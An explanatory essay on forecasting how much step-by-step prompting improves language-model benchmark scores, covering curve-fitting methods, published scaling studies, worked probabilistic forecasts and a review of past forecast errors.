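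METR revised its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities that bear on AI research as improving quickly and "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on work that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

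Software tasks with automatic checks are easy to score, but strong models fail fewer and fewer of them. Judgment tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but people have to score them, and a score of zero is little help in judging how close a model is to succeeding. If staff had rated 20 designs and rejected them all, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%. Partial credit or ratings on a scale would show earlier whether the designs are getting better.

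### The bias from replacing tests

Evaluators tend to replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones. This keeps the scores informative, but it can change the trend in the gain. Suppose a method always triples a model's odds of a right answer, and an evaluator measures the gain on three tests. The next model has four times the first model's odds on every test.

| Model and tests | Direct answers (%) | Gains (points) | Average gain (points) |
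| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 20, 50, 80 | 23, 25, 12 | 20 |
| Next model, same tests | 50, 80, 94 | 25, 12, 4 | 14 |
| Next model, easiest test replaced by a harder one | 20, 50, 80 | 23, 25, 12 | 20 |

The method seems to be losing its value with fixed tests but seems as useful as before with the replacement. The gain in log-odds is 1.10 in every case. The average direct score is the same in the first and last rows, so someone who tracked only that average would conclude that the model had not improved.

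How evaluators choose the new questions can add a further bias. They often keep questions that current models got wrong, and some of those failures were bad luck. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will get about 500 wrong on the first attempt. If evaluators keep only those 500, the model will solve about half of them on a second attempt without having improved. If the failed attempts used written reasoning, the selection lowers the step-by-step score more than the direct one and makes the gain look too small. Using one set of models to choose the questions and another to measure the gain largely avoids this bias.

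A common scale such as the ECI reduces the bias, but only if enough models are scored on both old and new tests. In Krakauer's data, 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The missing scores followed a pattern, because nobody runs the newest models on the oldest tests, and the newest tests didn't exist when the early models came out. Comparing 2020 models with 2026 models therefore requires a series of overlapping comparisons, and their errors accumulate. If there are four comparisons, each with an independent standard error of 2 points, the overall result has a standard error of 4 points.

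Rerunning old models on new tests strengthens the links between the old and new tests. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new horizons fell within the earlier intervals. Some of the other models were no longer available, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. An evaluator who wants to follow the gain over several generations should therefore run both prompts on a new benchmark while the older models can still be tested. Keeping a few benchmarks that the best models have saturated also helps, because they still distinguish weaker models, and fitting the gain across models requires a wide range of capability.

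## Fitting curves that predict the gain in stronger models

The gain from step-by-step prompting is hard to extrapolate because it can start below zero, rise steeply and then shrink as direct answers catch up. Accuracy with either method alone is easier to predict, since on most benchmarks it only rises with capability. A forecaster can therefore fit one sigmoid to direct-answer accuracy and another to step-by-step accuracy, extend both to a stronger model, and subtract the first from the second.

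### The two-curve method

On a benchmark with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, each sigmoid is a straight line in log-odds. (Scores on other benchmarks need rescaling first.) If s is capability, the two lines are

direct log-odds = a₁ + b₁s

step-by-step log-odds = a₂ + b₂s.

Suppose the fitted line for the log-odds of a correct answer is −3 + 0.8s with direct prompting and −4 + 1.6s with step-by-step prompting. The forecaster converts each log-odds value to an accuracy, 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), and subtracts the direct accuracy from the step-by-step accuracy to get the predicted gain.

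| Capability (s) | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.7 | 1.8 | −2.9 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.3 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 35.4 | 69.0 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 36.7 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 99.6 | 13.8 |

The threshold is where the lines cross, at s = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₂ − b₁), which here is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The gain peaks at about 38 points near s = 3.6 and then falls, because step-by-step performance is approaching its maximum while direct performance is still improving. The gain has a threshold, a peak and a decline even though neither underlying curve changes abruptly at those points.

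Testing only the models at s = 0 and s = 1 would show losses of 2.9 and 1.7 points. A straight line through those two losses predicts a gain of about 2 points at s = 4, where the two curves give 36.7. The decline in the point gain at high s is just as easy to misread, because the gain in log-odds, −1 + 0.8s, keeps rising. At s = 6, written reasoning multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 45 but adds only 14 points.

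The method also covers tasks on which reasoning hurts strong models more. If the step-by-step line is the flatter of the two, the gain is positive below the crossing and negative above it. But two straight lines cross only once, so the method can't describe a gain that changes sign twice.

To fit each line, the forecaster chooses a and b to maximize

Σ [ r ln p + (n − r) ln(1 − p) ],

where the sum runs over models, r is the number of right answers out of n, and p is the accuracy the curve gives for that model. This counts a score of 1% and a score of 3% as quite different, as they are in log-odds. Ordinary least squares on the accuracies would treat them as nearly the same.

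The precision of the fitted lines depends mostly on whether any tested model is past the threshold. With only the models at s = 0 and s = 1, each tested on 1,319 questions (the size of the GSM8K test set), sampling error alone gives the predicted gain at s = 3 a 95% interval of about 6 to 61 points. Adding a third model at s = 2 narrows the interval to about 26 to 41 points. Both intervals assume the lines are straight, so the true uncertainty is larger.

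### The 2024 test on 77 models

The fullest early test of this method comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Researchers who study a new prompting method usually have three to five models from one series, which is too few to fit a curve. Ruan and colleagues pooled public models from many series instead. For step-by-step prompting, they proceeded as follows:

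1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 series on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and programming. They left out GSM8K, because it was the benchmark they wanted to predict.
2. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the scores that preserve most of the differences between models. In their analysis of the full set of benchmarks, three such sums captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%.
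3. They split the models by training compute. The 47 that took no more than Meta's Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) were for fitting, and the other 30 were for testing.
4. They ran GSM8K with eight worked examples that included the reasoning, and again with examples that left it out. They fitted a sigmoid to each set of scores, with the three numbers as inputs.
5. They extended both curves to the 30 larger models and compared the predictions with the measured scores.

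The curves predicted the larger models' accuracy well under both prompts, and better than curves based on training compute or model size. Models seldom reason unasked when the example questions in the prompt have bare answers, so the direct curve in this study is probably fair.

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. With C as this equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations, their formulas for GSM8K are

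direct log-odds = 1.09 log₁₀ C − 4.77

step-by-step log-odds = 2.04 log₁₀ C − 5.53.

The lines cross at log₁₀ C = 0.8, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations. The formulas give these accuracies.

| Llama 2-equivalent compute (operations) | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 10²² | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 10²³ | 7.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 18.2 | 64.3 | 46.1 |
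| 10²⁵ | 39.9 | 93.3 | 53.4 |
| 10²⁶ | 66.4 | 99.1 | 32.7 |

The curves cross at an accuracy of only 2%, where the gain is too small to measure. The gain reaches 5 points at about 4 × 10²² training operations, half the compute used to train Llama 2 7B. This agrees with the 2022 results, in which the smallest models to benefit on word problems were trained with about 10²³ operations. The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, since the largest training run listed for the 77 models used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

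On BIG-Bench Hard, after correction for guessing, the two slopes were closer together (1.26 and 1.62) than on GSM8K, so each tenfold increase in equivalent compute added 0.36 to the gain in log-odds, compared with 0.95 on GSM8K. Self-consistency had nearly the same slope as ordinary step-by-step prompting. By the GSM8K formulas, step-by-step reasoning adds 46 points at 10²⁴ operations, and voting over five solutions adds about 5 more.

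Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before they could know later models' scores. By September they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for step-by-step prompting were reasonable. Those for direct answers were "a bit off" but followed the trend, and both were more accurate than forecasts based on compute. Since the gain is the difference between the two curves, any error in the direct-answer curve carries over in full to the predicted gain. They don't report a separate error for that prediction.

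The test was also easier than the phrase "weaker models" suggests. The study split the models by compute rather than accuracy, so the 47 weaker models included some that were already good at written reasoning. One was Microsoft's Phi-2, for which the step-by-step formula gives 69%. The study therefore shows that curves fitted to models on both sides of the threshold extend well to larger models, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the threshold from models that were all below it.

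Ruan and colleagues came closer to that harder test on BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had listed as emergent. In one version, they chose which models to hold out by accuracy on the task instead of by compute. Some forecasts worked even when the models used to fit the curve scored only slightly above chance. The forecast intervals were wide for questions in Persian, where few of those models scored above chance.

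Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same predictions from 12 models as from all 47 when they chose the 12 to keep the expected prediction error low, which meant including whole series and a wide spread of capabilities. Randomly chosen models gave much worse predictions, even when there were 16 or more.

### Why capability predicted better than compute

Within one model series, capability rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. But each series has its own line, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. A single curve fitted to compute across several series mixes these lines.

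Two unusual models show how much this matters. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, was trained with more than four times the compute of Llama 2 7B but scored lower on MMLU (30.9% against 43.8%). Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained partly on synthetic text. The table compares two predictions of each model's GSM8K accuracy with step-by-step prompting. One applies the Llama 2 formula to the model's actual training compute, and the other uses the version of the formula that takes benchmark scores.

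| Model | Training compute (operations) | Predicted from compute (%) | Predicted from benchmarks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 17 | 16 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | 44 | 9 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 6 | 69 |

Compute did better on BIG-Bench Hard, possibly because averaging over many tasks removes noise, but it still missed the Phi models.

The benchmark formulas also suggest which abilities accompany a large gain. Ten more points on MMLU add 0.50 to the step-by-step log-odds and 0.15 to the direct log-odds, so the gap widens. Ten more points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, add 0.12 to the direct log-odds and almost nothing to the step-by-step log-odds. These weights reflect correlations between scores that mostly rise together, so they don't show that teaching a model more facts would increase its gain from written reasoning.

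Capability is harder to use in a forecast than compute, because a developer can plan a model's compute in advance but nobody knows its benchmark scores until it exists. The curves give the gain at a stated capability, so forecasting the gain for a future model also requires predicting its capability.

### How often performance follows a simple curve

Several studies had reported that plotting task performance against a simple transformation of a model's loss gives a straight line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in one of these studies and found a close fit to such a line in only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

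Changing the setup could change the type of trend. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. When Lourie and colleagues compared two training corpora at the same loss, the one that seemed to give better results on a question-answering test depended on whether they measured loss on ordinary web text or program code.

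The 39% doesn't measure how often the two-curve method works, because Lourie and colleagues used loss rather than a capability measure drawn from other benchmarks, and they counted S-shaped rises as irregular. Such rises are hard to extrapolate from the flat part, but a sigmoid can describe them once some models score above the floor. A sigmoid can't describe a task on which performance rises and then falls, and the two-curve method needs a sigmoid to fit the scores from both prompts. Plotting both sets of scores before fitting the curves is therefore a sensible precaution. A missing trend may also reflect a narrow range of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one group's models showed no trend, while the other group's models, which covered a wider range of loss, showed a clear one.

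Multiple-choice accuracy can be hard to predict because the steps used to compute it weaken its correlation with compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied these steps in five model families and on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct option among all possible continuations of the text. This probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they divided it by the total probability of the listed options, the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to 40%. The share fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

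Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probability of the most likely wrong option changes with scale. These changes don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. Using the Brier score, which removed some jumps in the 2023 dispute over scoring, didn't restore the correlation.

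This affects direct answers to multiple-choice questions most, because the model picks an option straight away. GSM8K questions don't list options, which may be one reason the two-curve method did well on them. A forecaster working with MMLU or GPQA Diamond should expect a noisier direct curve, and can record the probabilities of both the right option and the most likely wrong one.

### Shifting the threshold by fine-tuning

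When every available model is at the floor, there is no slope to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, to forecast how stronger models will perform. Accuracy leaves the floor at a weaker model with fine-tuning than with prompting, and at a still weaker one with more examples. A forecaster can measure how this point moves with the number of examples, then extrapolate back to the handful that fit in a prompt to estimate where prompted models will leave the floor.

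Snell and colleagues described accuracy as flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line from there:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k (ln D)^α + c.

They fitted A, B, k, α and c together, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

They used OpenLLaMA, a public series of models whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They fine-tuned checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on samples of different sizes and predicted the loss at which accuracy would start to rise with prompting alone. They then checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value.

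The predictions worked only from models fairly close to the threshold. Snell and colleagues held back the better checkpoints and found that they could predict the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar, the models had to have about half the compute needed. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones narrowly failed.

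Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they couldn't check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems on the first attempt. After fine-tuning all three, the researchers predicted that prompting would begin to work at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data. The threshold was 0.15 below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. An error of 0.1 in the loss could make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of almost three.

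Fine-tuning can predict the point where accuracy starts to rise, but not how large the gain will be. To study step-by-step prompting, an evaluator could fine-tune one set of checkpoints on questions with full solutions and another on questions with only the answers, then predict a threshold for each. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would also need care, because training on written solutions can teach a small model to reason in ways that a prompt could not have elicited.

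### Measuring how well a model follows a solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right next step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to measure progress without having models generate answers. They ran each model over a solution by an expert, usually a stronger model, and recorded the probabilities it gave at every token. From these they computed ten statistics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely. Each statistic could be averaged in eight ways, for instance with more weight on rare tokens, which made 80 measures in all.

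A combination of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models on benchmarks left out of the fitting with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 is the exact order), compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. No single measure worked everywhere, and the best one available without knowing the answers averaged 0.54.

Patel and colleagues tested extrapolation on checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much compute. Predictions from the new measures were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for extrapolation from loss and 5.5 from compute. The new measures gave the best prediction on only five of the ten benchmarks, and their advantage came from avoiding large errors. Their largest error was 6.9 points, while the other two methods each had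 one of about 13.

These measures should suit the step-by-step curve, because expert solutions consist of written steps. For the direct curve, the natural counterpart is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer immediately after the question. However, the extrapolation results come from one model of one size, and none of the ten benchmarks tests hard reasoning.

### Letting a network learn the shape of the curve

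*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a curve chosen in advance with a small neural network that learns from past training runs how accuracy tends to develop. The network uses a model's accuracy so far, the amount of further training, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text to predict a range of likely accuracies after that training.

The network was trained on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 points, against 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to loss, even though the sigmoids were given the true future loss. The sigmoids' error was about four times as large on model families not used in fitting as on new runs of models that were.

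About 90% of the improvement over the sigmoids came from training the network on past accuracy curves, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were also well calibrated, with 80% intervals that contained 77.6% of the true results.

This method predicts the later part of a training run that has already begun. Going from a fifth of a run to its end is a fivefold increase in compute, much less than the difference between some model generations. Hu and colleagues tested only classification tasks, so it is not yet known how well the method works when a model has to write out a solution. The method also gives no equation for the threshold, so a forecaster would have to run it for both prompts and look for the point where the predictions cross.

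### Allowing for later training

All of these methods struggle when developers improve models after the main round of training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by predicting the best result developers get from a given amount of compute. They collected about 5,000 existing evaluations of openly available models and ran about 2,000 more. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid of log compute that 98% of the models should fall below. To get this boundary, they penalized a prediction that was too low 49 times as heavily as one that was too high by the same amount.

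Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked whether 98% of the next period's models fell below it. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and two other benchmarks, the share that did was within 2 percentage points of 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, the boundary kept rising, so too many newer models scored above it. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary was 54% on those problems, 70% on BIG-Bench Hard and 42% on GPQA.

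Later training helped most on the kind of task where written reasoning helps. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on the hard MATH problems. A curve fitted to base models can therefore greatly underestimate the mathematics performance developers will get from the same compute.

Zhang and colleagues compared periods only within the range of compute that both covered, so these checks did not extend to larger models. A boundary that ignored compute missed its target share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid, so knowing the compute helped, but only modestly.

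Subtracting a direct boundary from a step-by-step boundary would not give the gain of any actual model either, because the best direct score at a given level of compute may come from a model trained to answer briefly and the best step-by-step score from one trained to reason. An evaluator who wants an upper estimate of the gain should calculate the gain for each model and then fit the boundary to those gains.

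### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Distance tested | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability curves (Ruan and colleagues) | Benchmark scores and both prompts on 12 to 47 models | Up to 75 times the compute of the largest fitted model | Lower than with compute; no figure for the gain |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Many fine-tuning runs on checkpoints of a small model | 2 to 4 times the compute | Under 0.1 in loss |
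| Following solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions and early checkpoints | 18 times the compute, within one training run | 2.4 points |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | 144 past training runs and the start of a new one | 5 times the compute, within one training run | 2.0 points |
| Upper boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Thousands of evaluated models | Later models in the same range of compute | Share below the boundary within 2 points on four of six benchmarks |

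The errors are in different units and come from different tasks, so they don't show which methods are more accurate. The extrapolation distances aren't comparable either. The factor of 75 for capability curves makes the prediction look harder than it was, because some of the small models in the fit were about as capable as much larger ones.

The capability curves are the only method that has been tested on step-by-step prompting itself, and they need only ordinary evaluations. They are the best starting point if at least a few models are above the floor under both prompts. If none are, fine-tuning can suggest whether the threshold is within about four times the current compute. Following expert solutions takes less compute and can show whether models are improving, but Patel and colleagues didn't test whether it can locate a threshold. The neural network suits a developer who is partway through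 a training run. The upper boundary is most useful for checking whether the other forecasts leave enough room for later training.

### How the fits fail

If all the step-by-step scores are near zero, many slopes fit them about equally well. Software will still return a single best curve, often with a misleadingly exact threshold. It helps to refit the curves without the strongest model, because a large change in the predicted threshold means the prediction depended heavily on that model.

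Mixing baselines in one fit can badly distort the predicted gain. In the example with two lines, suppose the model at s = 3 reasons without being asked on 40% of questions and gets those right as often as it would with step-by-step prompting. Its direct score is then 48.9% instead of 35.4%. A line through that score and the correct one at s = 1 predicts 74% direct accuracy at s = 4, and the predicted gain falls from 36.7 points to 18. Combining old scores from papers that used worked examples with new scores from a plain request causes the same problem.

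Later training may raise a small model's step-by-step accuracy without raising its direct accuracy to match. The 2024 formulas for GSM8K imply that a model scoring 93% with step-by-step prompting should score about 40% when answering directly. In the tests by Ariel and colleagues, Ministral 3 8B reached that step-by-step score but only 23.9% directly. Mistral Large 3 scored 55.5% directly, above the 48% the formulas imply. The comparison is only rough because the prompts differed from those of 2024. Since a single capability number can't capture this effect of training, a forecaster can fit separate curves for base models, instruction-trained models and models with built-in reasoning, or let the intercepts differ between them.

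Assuming the wrong ceiling distorts the two curves unequally, because the step-by-step curve reaches the ceiling first. Suppose the true ceiling in the example is 95%, but the forecaster assumes 100% and has only the models at s = 4 and s = 5. The fitted step-by-step slope is then 0.72 instead of 1.6, and the direct slope is 0.73 instead of 0.8. The lines are almost parallel, which would wrongly imply that written reasoning helps even the weakest models. Including weaker models in the fit would expose the error, because their measured losses would be far from the predicted gains.

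## Turning the fit into a forecast and checking it against outcomes

The two-curve fit predicts accuracy at a given capability, but people usually want a forecast for a date. The forecaster therefore also has to estimate how capable models will be by then, decide which methods count, and allow for possible error in the fitted threshold.

### Stating the question

The forecast question should specify the benchmark, the scoring rule, the date and the allowed methods. In 2022 one Google model scored 33.6% on MATH with a single attempt per problem and 50.3% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer. A forecaster who hadn't said whether taking the most common answer was allowed could have claimed either score.

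A forecast should also specify what happens if the measure stops working. In January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then, so she put nearly 80% of her probability on outcomes for which nobody could score the forecast precisely.

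### A worked forecast

Suppose a method has not yet helped on some benchmark, and we want to forecast the best model's score with it in November 2027.

1. **Capability at the date.** The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 174 in November 2026, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. That puts the best model at 188 a year later. The forecaster adds a standard deviation of 5 points, because the pace may change.
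2. **The threshold.** Suppose smaller models and similar methods suggest a threshold around 186, with a standard deviation of 6.
3. **The chance of passing it.** If both uncertainties follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and are independent, the chance is Φ( (188 − 186) / √(5² + 6²) ) = Φ(0.26), or about 60%. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its mean.
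4. **Accuracy on each side.** The fitted curves give, say, 60% if the model is past the threshold and 15% if it isn't.
5. **The combination.** The mean is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 15 = 42%.

Neither case predicts a score near the overall mean of 42%. If scores vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 8 points in one case, and around 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points in the other, a score has only about a 5% chance of falling within 7 points of that mean. About nine tenths of the variance comes from not knowing whether the model will pass the threshold.

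The forecaster should therefore report both cases with their probabilities, because the mean alone can lead to a bad decision. A team that will adopt the method only if accuracy exceeds 50% might reject it because the mean is 42%, even though the chance of exceeding 50% is about 54%.

Using one accuracy for each side of the threshold is a simplification, since the gain usually grows as a model moves further past it. A simulation can account for this growth by drawing a capability and a threshold at random, reading the accuracy off the curves, and repeating this several thousand times. If the curves rise slowly, the two groups of scores merge into one, and the mean is a reasonable summary.

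The two uncertainties may also be correlated, because later training can both raise a model's capability and lower the threshold. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance of passing falls from 60% to 58%.

The assumed pace of progress matters much more. At 7 points a year, the chance of passing would be 26%, and at 28 points a year it would be 98%. Changes of that size do happen. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, notes that the best score on the index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was the same change in training, arriving later. If so, a forecaster could track each developer's adoption of new methods as well as the overall trend.

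### Methods nobody has invented yet

If the forecast is for the best score by a certain date, methods invented before then count. A forecast based only on known methods will therefore tend to be too low, because new methods can raise the best score but can't lower it.

The MATH benchmark is the standard case. In 2021, when the record score was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, organized a contest on the platform Hypermind to forecast the best score in future years. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%. At the very end of that month, Google published a score of 50.3% from Minerva, a language model for mathematics. The forecasters had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025.

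*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) lets us separate most of the causes of the jump. The paper is about Minerva, which Google made by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics.

| Model and method | MATH accuracy (%) | Added (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 540B, worked examples with reasoning | 8.8 | |
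| Minerva 540B, same form of prompt | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Minerva 540B, most common of 64 answers | 50.3 | 16.7 |

The extra training contributed most, and voting came next. Step-by-step prompting can have added at most 8.8 points to PaLM before that training, since direct answers can't score below zero. It may have added much more afterwards, because Minerva was trained on a great deal of worked-out mathematics, but we can't tell without a direct-answer score for Minerva. Size mattered less than training, since the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1% with a single attempt, more than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

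In the summer of 2021, researchers had not yet published chain-of-thought prompting or self-consistency voting. A forecaster couldn't have included those methods in a fitted curve, but could have allowed for new methods of that kind. The outcome also depended on the closing date. Minerva's paper lists 6.9% as the best earlier published result, so a question that closed a week sooner would have resolved below the median forecast.

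A forecaster can leave room for new methods by adding an explicit chance that one works where the known ones fail. In the worked example, known methods fail to pass the threshold 40% of the time. If there is a 25% chance that a new method would succeed in those cases, the total chance of passing is 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 70%. The forecaster can combine the chances of several candidates already in development in the same way. Three independent candidates with a 20% chance each give a 49% chance that at least one works. Real candidates often depend on the same advance, which would lower that figure.

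The 25% is hard to estimate, and the best available guide is probably a backtest. The forecaster makes a forecast as of each of several past dates, using only the methods known then, and notes how far later results exceeded it. Most backtests will use benchmarks that people still talk about, which may be the ones with the largest surprises. It is safer to choose benchmarks by a rule, such as including every benchmark that a particular leaderboard carried at the time.

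### Improvements as equivalent compute

New methods help on different benchmarks, so their gains in points are hard to compare. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared them using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. They reviewed published results on prompting, tool use, agent software, ways of selecting among solutions, and generated training data. Most of the methods had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5, and some had one of more than 20.

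They also found that when such a method requires further training, that training typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run. An existing model can therefore cross a threshold between releases, and a forecast based on the expected date of the next large training run could miss it.

For a method with a threshold, though, the factor isn't constant. The GSM8K formulas that Ruan and colleagues fitted in 2024 make it possible to calculate the factor for step-by-step prompting. If C is Llama 2-equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ operations, and C′ is the compute at which direct answers would do as well as step-by-step answers do at C, then

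log₁₀(C′ / C) = 0.87 log₁₀ C − 0.70.

| Llama 2-equivalent compute (operations) | Compute-equivalent gain of step-by-step prompting |
| --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 0.2 |
| 10²² | 1.5 |
| 10²³ | 11 |
| 10²⁴ | 83 |

A factor below 1 means the method does harm. Someone who measured the gain at 10²² operations and applied the resulting factor of 1.5 to a model with a hundred times the compute would have missed almost all of the benefit. The last figure also relies on extending the direct-answer line far beyond any model in the data. Reports of a compute-equivalent gain should therefore state the capability at which it was measured.

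Multiplying the factors for different methods can also greatly overstate their combined effect. Voting and a separate checking program, for example, may correct many of the same errors.

### Recent forecasts and their errors

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts against about 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at predicting geopolitical events).

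Two of his forecasts for the end of 2026 covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The table shows them with the 2021 forecast for MATH. The last column gives the observed odds of a right answer divided by the forecast odds.

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, for June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 | 7 |
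| LiveCodeBench Pro, for the end of 2026 | 23 | 53, by the end of 2025 | 4 |
| FrontierMath, for the end of 2026 | 32 | 94, by September 2026 | 33 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both questions. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of 6 hours seemed on track in October.

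He names two mistakes he made, one of which was to read low scores linearly. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, but on a log-odds scale, which corrects this distortion, it is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

That mistake can't explain most of the FrontierMath error. Todd also forecast 97% for 2030, so he expected log-odds to rise by about 1.06 a year between the two dates. Starting from the actual score of 40% at the end of 2025, that pace gives about 60% by September 2026, far below 94%. The actual log-odds rose roughly four times as fast as he expected.

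The other mistake was that Todd often forecast a value halfway between two trends, like the 42% in the worked example. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue or progress would return to its older rate. Giving each trend its own probability would have shown how high the score might go. Cotra faced a similar choice. She started from about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster.

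The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In effect, he expected a threshold that now looks lower or absent.

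Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Company leaders were usually somewhat too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue may also prove too high. He and most other forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now.

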